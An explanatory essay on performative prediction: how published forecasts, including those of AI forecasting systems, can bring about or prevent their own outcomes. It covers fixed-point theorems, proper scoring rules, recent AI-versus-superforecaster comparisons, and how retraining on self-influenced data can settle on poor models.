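# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts: when AI predictions move markets and policy

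## How a published forecast can change its own outcome

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Either can happen when people who see the forecast can affect what it predicts, which is true of most of economics and politics but very little of astronomy. Economists and sociologists have argued about these effects since the 1920s, nearly always with human or official forecasters in mind. The debate now extends to AI, because AI systems forecast political and economic events about as well as the best people do, and far more cheaply.

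Suppose a forecasting system with a good record publishes a 60% chance that a rice-importing country will run short before the next harvest, although nothing is wrong with the crop. Households buy a second sack, shopkeepers reorder early, and traders hold back stock because they expect a better price next month. As the price climbs, a neighbouring government that normally exports rice worries about its own voters and bans exports. A month later the shelves are empty, and the forecast appears accurate even though it helped cause the shortage. Parts of this sequence have happened in rice markets, most famously in 2008. Nobody has yet documented a case in which an AI forecast alone set off a bank run, a hoarding wave or an export ban.

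### Public forecasts and the response function

The same 60% forecast could not have emptied any shelves if the system's owners had kept it to themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this distinction to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who in 1954 separated private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events. The difference depends on whether a forecast reaches people whose actions can affect the outcome. A forecast on a website that no rice buyer reads therefore counts as private, while a confidential memo to the one minister who can ban exports counts as public.

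In this section, p is the published probability of an event, and b is the probability of the event if the forecaster publishes nothing. The response function R(p) gives the probability of the event once p is published. A forecast is self-fulfilling when R(p) is greater than b, self-defeating when R(p) is less than b, and accurate when R(p) equals p. R(0) need not equal b, because announcing a 0% chance of a shortage may calm people who were already nervous.

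Suppose the chance of a rice shortage is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point of published probability adds half a point to the true chance. If p is the published probability, the true chance is R(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p. Publishing 60% raises the true chance to 40%, so the forecast quadruples the risk and is still 20 points too high. Publishing 20% raises the true chance to exactly 20%, so the forecast is accurate, but publishing it caused half of the risk.

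So influence and accuracy are separate quantities. Influence is the distance between R(p) and b, and error is the distance between R(p) and p. With invented numbers:

| Forecast | Published, p | Chance with no forecast, b | Chance after publication, R(p) | Effect on the event | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice shortage, loud warning | 60% | 10% | 40% | +30 points (self-fulfilling) | 20 points too high |
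| Rice shortage, mild warning | 20% | 10% | 20% | +10 points (self-fulfilling) | none |
| Patient returns to hospital | 70% | 70% | 20% | −50 points (self-defeating) | 50 points too high |
| Traffic jam | 40% | 70% | 40% | −30 points (self-defeating) | none |
| Storm makes landfall | 80% | 80% | 80% | none | none |

The hospital row follows an example in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictive models that alter what they predict. A model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, the staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays at home. The 70% forecast would have been exactly right if it had been kept private, but it looks badly wrong after the staff act on it, even though it served the hospital's purpose.

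A self-defeating forecast, in the sense used here, can still be accurate. When a traffic service warns of a likely jam, some drivers take another road, which lowers the risk. A service that understands how drivers react can publish a 40% chance of a jam and be right, because the forecast diverts just enough drivers to bring the risk down to 40%.

A storm bulletin may greatly change the number of people who drown by prompting them to evacuate the coast, but it has no influence on the storm's landfall, which is why the last row shows zero. It therefore makes little sense to call a forecast influential without naming the outcome it influences.

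Some of the clearest examples involve forecasts about one person. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose model rates a borrower as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which can cause the borrower to default. They also describe models that estimate whether a patient will die. A high estimate can persuade doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. This second forecast was self-fulfilling if the patient would have lived with treatment, but the hospital's records show only the estimate and the death, not what would have happened if treatment had continued.

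### Merton's bank

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, set his example in 1932 at an invented bank, the Last National, whose president has every reason to be proud of it. The bank is solvent and holds much of its money in liquid form. One Wednesday morning the president notices two dozen men from the steel plant and the mattress factory queuing at the tellers' windows, which is strange, since they normally get their pay on Saturday. A rumour of insolvency has gone round. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so as more depositors act on the rumour it comes closer to being true, and the long lines grow longer. That Wednesday is the bank's last. (Economists later worked out why joining such a queue can be each depositor's best choice.)

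Merton's definition is narrower than the one above. For him, the prophecy starts as a "false definition of the situation" and evokes behaviour that makes it true. This works for a rumour such as "the bank is insolvent", which is either true or false when somebody says it, but works badly for "there is a 30% chance that the bank will fail this year", which no single outcome can prove true or false. Comparing what happens after a forecast is published with what would have happened without it covers both cases. Merton made that comparison himself in a footnote on the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but then set the type aside. Such a prophecy fails to come true because it turns behaviour from the course it would otherwise have taken.

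Merton also saw why such prophecies are hard to expose. The prophet will point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. We know otherwise only because Merton invented the bank and says it would have survived for years. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, calls the bank a fictitious parable and notes that Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. He had something closer to evidence there. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with few job openings except strikebreaking. Merton wrote that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in the industries where unions later admitted Black workers. Other things also changed in those decades, so this was not an experiment, but it is better evidence than the bank for the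 direction of causation.

The philosopher Karl Popper called this idea the Oedipus effect, and machine learning researchers now write of performative prediction, meaning prediction that affects the outcome it predicts. The idea predates Merton. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner start their history with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 believed this feedback made economic forecasting impossible.

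Three better-known ideas are closely related. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. This can happen without a forecast if people are rewarded for a high number. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that statistical relationships estimated under one government policy may break down under another, because people change their expectations when the policy changes. The investor George Soros uses "reflexivity" to mean a broader feedback loop between beliefs and economic facts, which can also occur without a published forecast. For example, banks may lend more freely because house prices are rising, and the loans then push prices up further.

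### Scoring a probability

All of this assumes that we can judge how good a forecast is, which takes some care when the forecast is a probability. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a rice shortage and none occurs, that does not show the forecaster was wrong, and we need a long run of forecasts to judge how good they are.

One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

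Scoring rules reward calibration and informativeness together. The most common is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It equals (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A fully confident forecast scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the event happens on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is calibrated at both, averages 0.09.

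The Brier score is also proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating an honest belief. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is q and announces p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Somebody who believes 70% but announces 90% for effect has an expected score of 0.25 instead of 0.21. But this derivation treats q as fixed. If the announcement changes the probability, R(p) replaces q, the second term also varies with p, and the proof no longer holds.

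A forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with other forecasters' scores on the same or equally hard questions. As Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are whether the sun will rise. Much of the dispute about AI forecasters is about whether anyone has really managed to make that comparison.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

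Current AI forecasters are usually large language models inside software that searches for evidence and turns it into a probability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that these systems do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One of them, built by Preseen, a company he works with, read through Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents to answer a single tournament question. De Neufville is a skilled forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

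AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with an exceptional record on such questions. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people an average of 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. An infallible forecaster would score 100, and somebody who always says 50% would score 50. Those two values fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score, so 68.9 corresponds to a B of about 0.097. Harford seems right that the best forecasters do much better than guessing but are still far from knowing what will happen.

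The tie between the AI systems and the superforecasters is less certain than their precise scores suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes parity only as likely. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It does so with an extrapolation that it admits grows less reliable over time.

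Contests on shared questions avoid that problem. The forecasting site Metaculus opens its Metaculus Cup to both people and machines. On 20 August, a bot named laertes led the summer 2026 Cup with 661 points, the best human had 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second when the Cup closed in September. De Neufville, writing before the Cup closed, cautioned that such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

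*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a stricter Metaculus test that compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). Two equally good teams would nearly always differ by at least that much. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. AI forecasts therefore vary widely in quality, and someone who consults an arbitrary bot may get a worse forecast than the best bots would give.

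Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to clients, reports in *Not So Fast* that language models have not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. The firm has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also cites the large lead that Metaculus's professionals held in earlier seasons, which has since disappeared. Its better argument is that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the news doesn't justify it. If traders then follow the AI system, each may treat the other's moves as independent evidence.

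AI forecasts are already public. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published probabilities from the AI companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus community in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). In finance, Roberts (2026) found in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* that a start-up called Samaya beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. Chief executives work hard to meet analysts' estimates, so if investors came to trust an AI earnings forecast, managers would aim to meet that too.

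Working out R(p) means answering a conditional question about how the outcome will differ if the forecast is published. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. A strong tournament record therefore does not guarantee that a system can predict the effect of publishing its own forecasts.

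## Whether a published forecast can come true

A system that could perfectly predict the effect of its own forecasts would still need to find one that comes true after publication. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that no such forecast exists in economics. Two papers from 1954 contain a short mathematical proof that one can exist, and much of the later debate has been about the proof's assumptions.

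### Morgenstern's argument

Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers* that Morgenstern wrote his book on economic forecasting at Harvard, and that one of its targets was the Harvard Economic Service. The service predicted the course of business from three curves, labelled A, B and C, which tracked speculation, business and money. Morgenstern thought the economy was far too complex to follow such regular patterns.

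Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, sorts his objections into three kinds, concerning data, processes and people. Economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical induction, and the mechanisms behind prices were too irregular to yield more than loose laws. Both complaints would count just as much against a forecast locked in a drawer. Only the objection about people depends on publication, and it runs roughly like this:

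1. An authoritative forecast reaches many consumers and firms, and they believe it.
2. People who believe it change what they plan to buy, sell or produce.
3. Their new plans change the economy that the forecast described.
4. The change makes the forecast false.
5. If the forecaster allows for this reaction and publishes a corrected forecast, people react to the correction, and so on without end.

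A widely accepted forecast, Morgenstern wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

Morgenstern compared the forecaster's position to the duel between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes flees on a train to Dover that stops at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get out at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and wait at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train. Morgenstern called the paradox insoluble and thought it got worse with more than two people. In their 1944 book on game theory, he and the mathematician John von Neumann solved it by having both men choose their stops at random.

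Morgenstern was right that publishing a forecast changes behaviour, but he assumed mistakenly that the change always makes the forecast false. At Merton's bank, the change made the forecast come true. An endless series of corrections can also converge on an answer, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... converges to 1.

### Why a correct forecast usually exists

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, examined whether a published price forecast can come true. In the same year, Herbert Simon examined the question for elections, where a published forecast may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). All three looked for a forecast that already allows for the reaction to it, which is called a fixed point of the response function, R(p) = p. Some researchers call every fixed point self-fulfilling,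 even if publishing it lowers the risk, as with the 40% traffic forecast.

The three men showed that at least one fixed point exists whenever R is continuous, that is, whenever a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this result the GMS theorem, after the three men's initials.

The proof for a single probability is short. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the true chance exceeds the published one. Since R(0) and R(1) are probabilities, R(0) ≥ 0 and R(1) ≤ 1, so g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. If R is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere, and at that p, R(p) = p. In Simon's picture, a curve drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. For forecasts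 of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

In theory, a forecaster can avoid an endless chain of corrections by publishing a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Suppose the true risk is R(p) = 0.70 − 0.75p when a traffic service publishes a risk of p, because each published percentage point diverts enough drivers to lower the true risk by three quarters of a point. If the service first announces 70%, the true risk drops to 17.5%. If it then announces 17.5%, the drivers come back and the risk rises to 57%. Further corrections give 27%, 49%, 33% and 45%. The corrections never stop, but each forecast is closer to 40% than the one before. If the drivers reacted twice as strongly, with R(p) = 1 − 1.5p, the swings would widen instead. But 40% would still be correct, and a service that knew the formula could solve for it and publish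 it immediately.

Knowing the formula is difficult. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. In the rice example, where R(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p, the correct forecast was 20%. If households only half believe the forecaster and so respond half as much, R(p) becomes 0.10 + 0.25p, the correct forecast is 13.3%, and a 20% forecast is 5 points too high. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension to farm markets, in which a perfect public forecast lets the price settle but an imperfect one prevents it from ever settling.

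A forecaster who is unsure of the response may not want to aim for the fixed point. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) traces this to a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the rice price would rise 10% with no forecast, and the forecaster expects each announced percentage point to add half a point, with a standard deviation of a quarter point. Announcing 20% is right on average, with an expected squared error of 25. Announcing 16% is 2 points too low on average, but its expected squared error is only 20, because a smaller announcement causes a smaller and more predictable reaction.

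The theorem does not answer Morgenstern's other objections. Grunberg and Modigliani reasonably concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, but Morgenstern blamed those difficulties on poor data and irregular mechanisms. If nobody can predict the harvest, knowing exactly how households respond to harvest forecasts will not help much.

The continuity assumption has drawn the most direct criticism. The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A voter does pick one candidate or the other, but this hardly matters in a large electorate. If ten million voters each change their minds at a different published forecast, the result moves in steps of one vote, and some forecast will be right to within one vote. Even when a single official decides, R can be continuous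 if the forecaster is unsure which forecast would make the official act.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claims only that a correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. "Most" seems about right, because it is easy to construct a self-defeating case in which no prediction is correct.

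### When the response jumps

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a deliberately simple example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing only if the published chance of a large outbreak is above 1/2. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. So R(p) = 1 when p is 1/2 or less, and R(p) = 0 when p is more than 1/2.

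No single probability is correct here. If the forecaster publishes 30%, the outbreak is certain to happen, and if they publish 80%, it is certain to be prevented. The smallest error comes from publishing exactly 50%, which is still 50 points too low. The proof fails because g jumps from +0.5 to just below −0.5 as p passes 1/2, without ever being zero. This is an example of Morgenstern's paradox, and no amount of data or computing power would help the forecaster find a correct number.

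Real officials are rarely so mechanical. Suppose the forecaster thinks the officials' threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%. R then falls steeply from 1 to 0 across that range without a jump, and a forecast of 50% is correct because the officials will act half the time. But a small change in the forecast can make it much less accurate. Publishing 51% lowers the true chance to 40%, which leaves the forecast off by eleven points.

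Some institutions do follow sharp rules. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. Such a rule is easy to audit and explain, which is presumably why schools use it, but it makes R jump at the cut-off, exactly where the forecast matters most. Boeken and colleagues' own solution is to replace the single overall probability with a separate chance of an outbreak for each action officials might take.

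### Choosing the forecast at random

Perdomo instead lets the forecaster randomise, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did in their answer to the train chase. He proves that such a forecaster can always achieve a form of calibration with a practical amount of data and computing, however abruptly outcomes respond to the forecasts. The 1954 theorem shows that a correct forecast exists but does not give a method for finding it when R is unknown.

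His forecaster handles a long series of cases, such as patients. Each case has features x, such as age and smoking history. The forecaster announces a forecast p, and the outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way. The only restrictions are that outcomes must lie within a bounded range and that forecasts must not change the features.

Perdomo checks the forecaster with a collection of tests. Each test is a formula c(x, p) that gives a case with features x and forecast p a weight between −1 and 1. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p), where y is the outcome, is close to zero. Weighting every case equally tests only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. Weighting smokers alone tests whether the forecasts for smokers are too high or too low, and weighting each case by p tests whether high forecasts are exaggerated.

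The method learns from one case at a time. Before announcing a forecast for a new patient, the algorithm adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast, y − p), giving more weight to those from similar patients and similar forecasts. The total therefore depends on the candidate forecast for the new patient. If the total at 100% is zero or positive, meaning that comparable outcomes have not fallen short of the forecasts, the algorithm announces 100%. If the total at 0% is zero or negative, it announces 0%. Otherwise the total is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, so by the intermediate value theorem it is zero somewhere in between, and the algorithm announces that value. After n cases it has used n forecasting rules, and it picks one of them at random for each later case.

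Perdomo uses the intermediate value theorem, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon did in 1954, but applies it to a different function. They had to assume that the public's response was continuous, whereas Perdomo needs continuity only in the algorithm's weighting of its own past errors, which its designer controls.

With m tests and n cases, the worst weighted error is at most

√(m/n) + 4√((ln m + ln(1/δ))/n),

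with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten tests, a million cases and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.012, or just over one percentage point. With ten thousand cases it is about 12 points. A national health system or a large lender may see a million cases, but nobody will get a million attempts at forecasting whether a particular government bans rice exports. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for predictions about individuals than for the runs and bans that worry policymakers.

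The bound above is also limited to a finite collection of tests that are continuous in p, meaning that nearly equal forecasts get nearly equal weights. It does not apply to a test of ordinary calibration at 70%, which is not continuous because it gives a weight of 1 to forecasts of 70% and 0 to forecasts of 70.001%.

Suppose the forecaster in the epidemic example tosses a coin to choose between announcing 50% and 50.001%. Officials do nothing whenever the forecast is 50%, and an outbreak follows, but they act whenever it is 50.001% and prevent one, so the coin toss determines which populations fall ill. Over many epidemics the average forecast is about 50% and outbreaks happen half the time, so the forecaster comes very close to passing any given continuous test. Yet every forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points, and anyone who reads the third decimal place can predict with certainty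 whether an outbreak will occur.

Perdomo has a gentler counterexample of his own, in which the event is always one point away from the forecast. If p is 50% or less, the true chance is p plus one point, and if p is above 50%, it is p minus one point. No fixed p is correct. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a value very slightly above it will be one point too low half the time and about one point too high the other half. Those errors cancel under any continuous test as the gap between the two announcements shrinks to nothing. (Perdomo's introduction states this for all bounded tests, but the theorem he proves requires continuity in p, and a test that picks out forecasts of exactly 50% would expose the one-point error.)

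This forecaster explains none of the variance in the outcomes. The announcement is always about 50%, the event happens about half the time, and the expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as for somebody who knows nothing. That is the worst score a constant forecast could get in this example. A forecaster who always announced 0% would make the true chance 1%, and one who always announced 100% would make it 99%. Both would be off by one percentage point every time, but their expected Brier score would be only 0.01 because they would have made the event almost perfectly predictable by nearly eliminating it or nearly guaranteeing it. If the event were an epidemic, the two forecasters would score equally well, but far more people would die when the forecast was always 100%.

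### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Even a smooth response can leave the forecaster with too many correct answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to take their money out, and the chance of a run becomes

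R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of those forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. The formula was invented to have three fixed points, but its shape is reasonable for a bank. A forecast of 0% leaves an 8% chance of a run, and a forecast of 100% leaves a 5% chance of no run. Between 30% and about 77%, each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by more than a point, presumably because depositors are reacting to each other as well as to the newspaper.

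That steep stretch makes several fixed points possible. R equals the forecast at every fixed point, so between any two of them R changes by exactly as much as the forecast does. This couldn't happen if R always changed by less than the forecast. The rice example, which has a slope of 0.5, therefore has only one correct forecast.

The three forecasts differ in what happens if the newspaper publishes a number slightly above or below them. Near a fixed point, R multiplies a small error by its slope there. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so a forecast of 11% gives a true chance of 10.4%, and a newspaper that then published 10.4% would have removed most of its error. Errors also shrink near 90%, where the slope is 0.64. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so each correction moves the forecast further from 60%. This makes 60% a tipping point, or unstable fixed point. Repeated corrections raise a forecast that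 starts slightly above it and lower one that starts slightly below.

Suppose the newspaper starts at 55% or 65% and keeps replacing its forecast with the true chance that the last one produced:

| Corrections made | Starting from 55% | Starting from 60% | Starting from 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 60.0% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
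| 15 | 10.4% | 60.0% | 88.7% |

The opening forecasts of 55% and 65% are each only about a point away from the chance they produce, so neither looks like a serious mistake. But after fifteen corrections, one newspaper is reporting a fairly safe bank and the other a bank that will almost certainly face a run, even though both started with the same bank and the same readers. In the table, readers respond to each new number as if they had never seen the earlier ones. This assumption is more realistic for an editor who works through the reactions before printing anything, or for a weekly forecast about a bank that is still open, than for a run already under way.

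Palacio-Vera draws a similar contrast from how individuals behave. He calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers" if they do the same, like depositors in a run. In a group with a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. If everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because people learn from the forecast what to expect from each other. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility. An AI system with an excellent record would be more credible than most forecasters, and so would have more influence over which outcome the trackers settle on.

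Suppose the chance of a run would be 10% if the newspaper printed nothing. Printing a forecast of 10% leaves the risk at 10%, printing 60% raises it to 60%, and printing 90% raises it to 90%, so all three forecasts are correct. The Brier score does not distinguish the 10% forecast, which does no harm, from the 90% forecast, which does the most, because both have an expected score of 0.09. An editor who had settled on 90% would see no reason in the results to change it, since nine in ten such banks would suffer runs, as forecast. A forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate and would have saved most of those banks.

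In the bank example, nearly everyone would choose the 10% forecast. In an election with a strong bandwagon effect, a forecast that a candidate has a 30% chance of winning and a forecast that she has a 70% chance could both be correct if published. A forecaster who knew this would have to decide how much to help the candidate before publishing either.

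## Models retrained on outcomes they helped to cause

An organisation can work for years with a model that changes its own outcomes and never notice. The model's errors grow, the staff assume that the world has moved on, and they retrain the model on the newest data, which the old model helped to produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when this habit leads to a settled model, and whether that model is any good. Their paper, *Performative Prediction*, founded the branch of machine learning of that name. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two of its four authors, later wrote the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*.)

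### The distribution map

A lender's model calculates a separate probability of default for each applicant from features such as income and number of credit lines, and its parameters, θ, determine how. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues therefore replace the response function R(p) with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that follows when the lender uses the model with parameters θ. The map covers both a borrower who defaults because a high forecast raised her interest rate and one who closes a credit line to improve his score, then repays as he would have anyway.

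The sensitivity of the map, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side contains the distance between the parameters of two models. W is the earth mover's distance between the distributions of data they produce. If you picture each distribution as a heap of earth, W is the least work, measured as amount times distance moved, needed to turn one heap into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, W is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. When ε is zero, the model has no influence on the data, and ordinary machine learning applies.

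If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models, with each model scored on the data its own use would produce. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so a lender who retrains it gets the same model back. Stability only requires the model to outperform the others on that data, even if another model would score better on the data its own use would produce.

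### A loan forecast that doubles defaults

Suppose a lender has thousands of similar borrowers and charges them higher interest when it forecasts a higher probability of default, p, and that the resulting default rate is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Before the lender had a model, it charged its lowest interest rate, and 20% of borrowers defaulted. It therefore starts with a forecast of 20%, and each year it replaces the forecast with the previous year's default rate.

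| Year | Forecast | Default rate | Brier score of this forecast | Score of next year's forecast on the same loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 0.220 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 0.230 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 35% | 37.5% | 0.235 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 38.8% | 0.238 | 0.237 |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Retraining halves the forecast's distance from 40% every year. At 40% the forecast is correct, and it is performatively stable because no other single number would have fitted those loans better. By then the default rate has doubled, and the score has worsened every year.

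Nobody at the lender has an obvious reason to object to retraining, because each new forecast beats the old one on last year's loans. The first time, the new forecast's error is 0.210 and the old one's is 0.220. The new forecast's error then rises to 0.230 on the following year's loans, because its use has pushed the default rate closer to 50%, where yes-or-no outcomes are hardest to predict. An analyst who did not know about the feedback would report that borrowers were becoming less predictable and that retraining was helping.

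To find the best forecast, we can put q = R(p) into the expected Brier score:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = p² − 2pq + q = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The p² terms cancel because the slope of R is exactly one half, so the error rises linearly with p. It is lowest, at 0.20, when the lender announces 0%, compared with 0.24 at the stable forecast of 40%. But the 0% forecast is false, since 20% of borrowers still default. Being 20 points too low adds 0.04 to the error, while the drop in defaults lowers it by 0.08 because rarer defaults are easier to predict.

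### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε is less than γ/β. Here γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the least rate at which its slope steepens as the parameters move away from their best values, and β is the most that this slope can change when a data point moves by one unit. Each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times what it was before.

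The proof follows any two models through one round of retraining. When used, the two models produce data that differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. This difference in the data changes the slope of the average loss by at most β times the size of the difference. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, a change in its slope moves its lowest point by at most that change divided by γ. The retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original two. If that factor is below 1, every round brings any two models closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem repeated retraining converges on the same model from any starting point.

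For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is that the slope of R is between −1 and 1. The lender's slope of 0.5 satisfies it.

A self-defeating forecast can easily violate it. Suppose a police force forecasts burglaries in many similar districts and sends patrols in proportion, so that a forecast of p makes the chance of a burglary R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 50% would be correct. If the force starts at 45% and retrains every week on the previous week's data, its next forecasts are 56%, 42.8%, 58.6% and 39.6%, and each miss is 1.2 times as large as the last. The twelfth retraining gives 5%. From the thirteenth onwards, the forecast alternates between 100% and 0%, because a forecast of 100% brings heavy patrols that prevent every burglary, and the resulting forecast of 0% removes the patrols and makes burglaries certain.

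Weak influence alone does not prevent such swings. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl-shaped curve. Because the loss has no curvature, retraining makes the model jump between two extremes, however small ε is.

Retraining can converge on a poor model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. For the lender, this limit is 50 percentage points and the actual gap is 40. If each percentage point added to the forecast raised the default rate by only 0.05 points, the stable forecast would be 21.1% and the best one 19.4%. Few lenders would care about that difference, so retraining is reasonable for a forecaster with little influence.

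When forecasts have more influence on outcomes, retraining can be the worst policy available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of all, even when retraining is certain to converge to it. This happens to a lender with R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. Retraining moves its forecast to 50%, which has an expected score of 0.25, where lower is better. Any other forecast would score better, and 0% and 100% would both score 0.10.

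### Learning and steering

A forecaster with influence can reduce its error in two ways. To separate them, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a new model θ with the model now in use, φ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's average error on today's data. Reducing it is learning, which is all that ordinary machine learning does. The bracketed term is the further change in error caused by the new model's effect on the data, and reducing error through that effect is steering.

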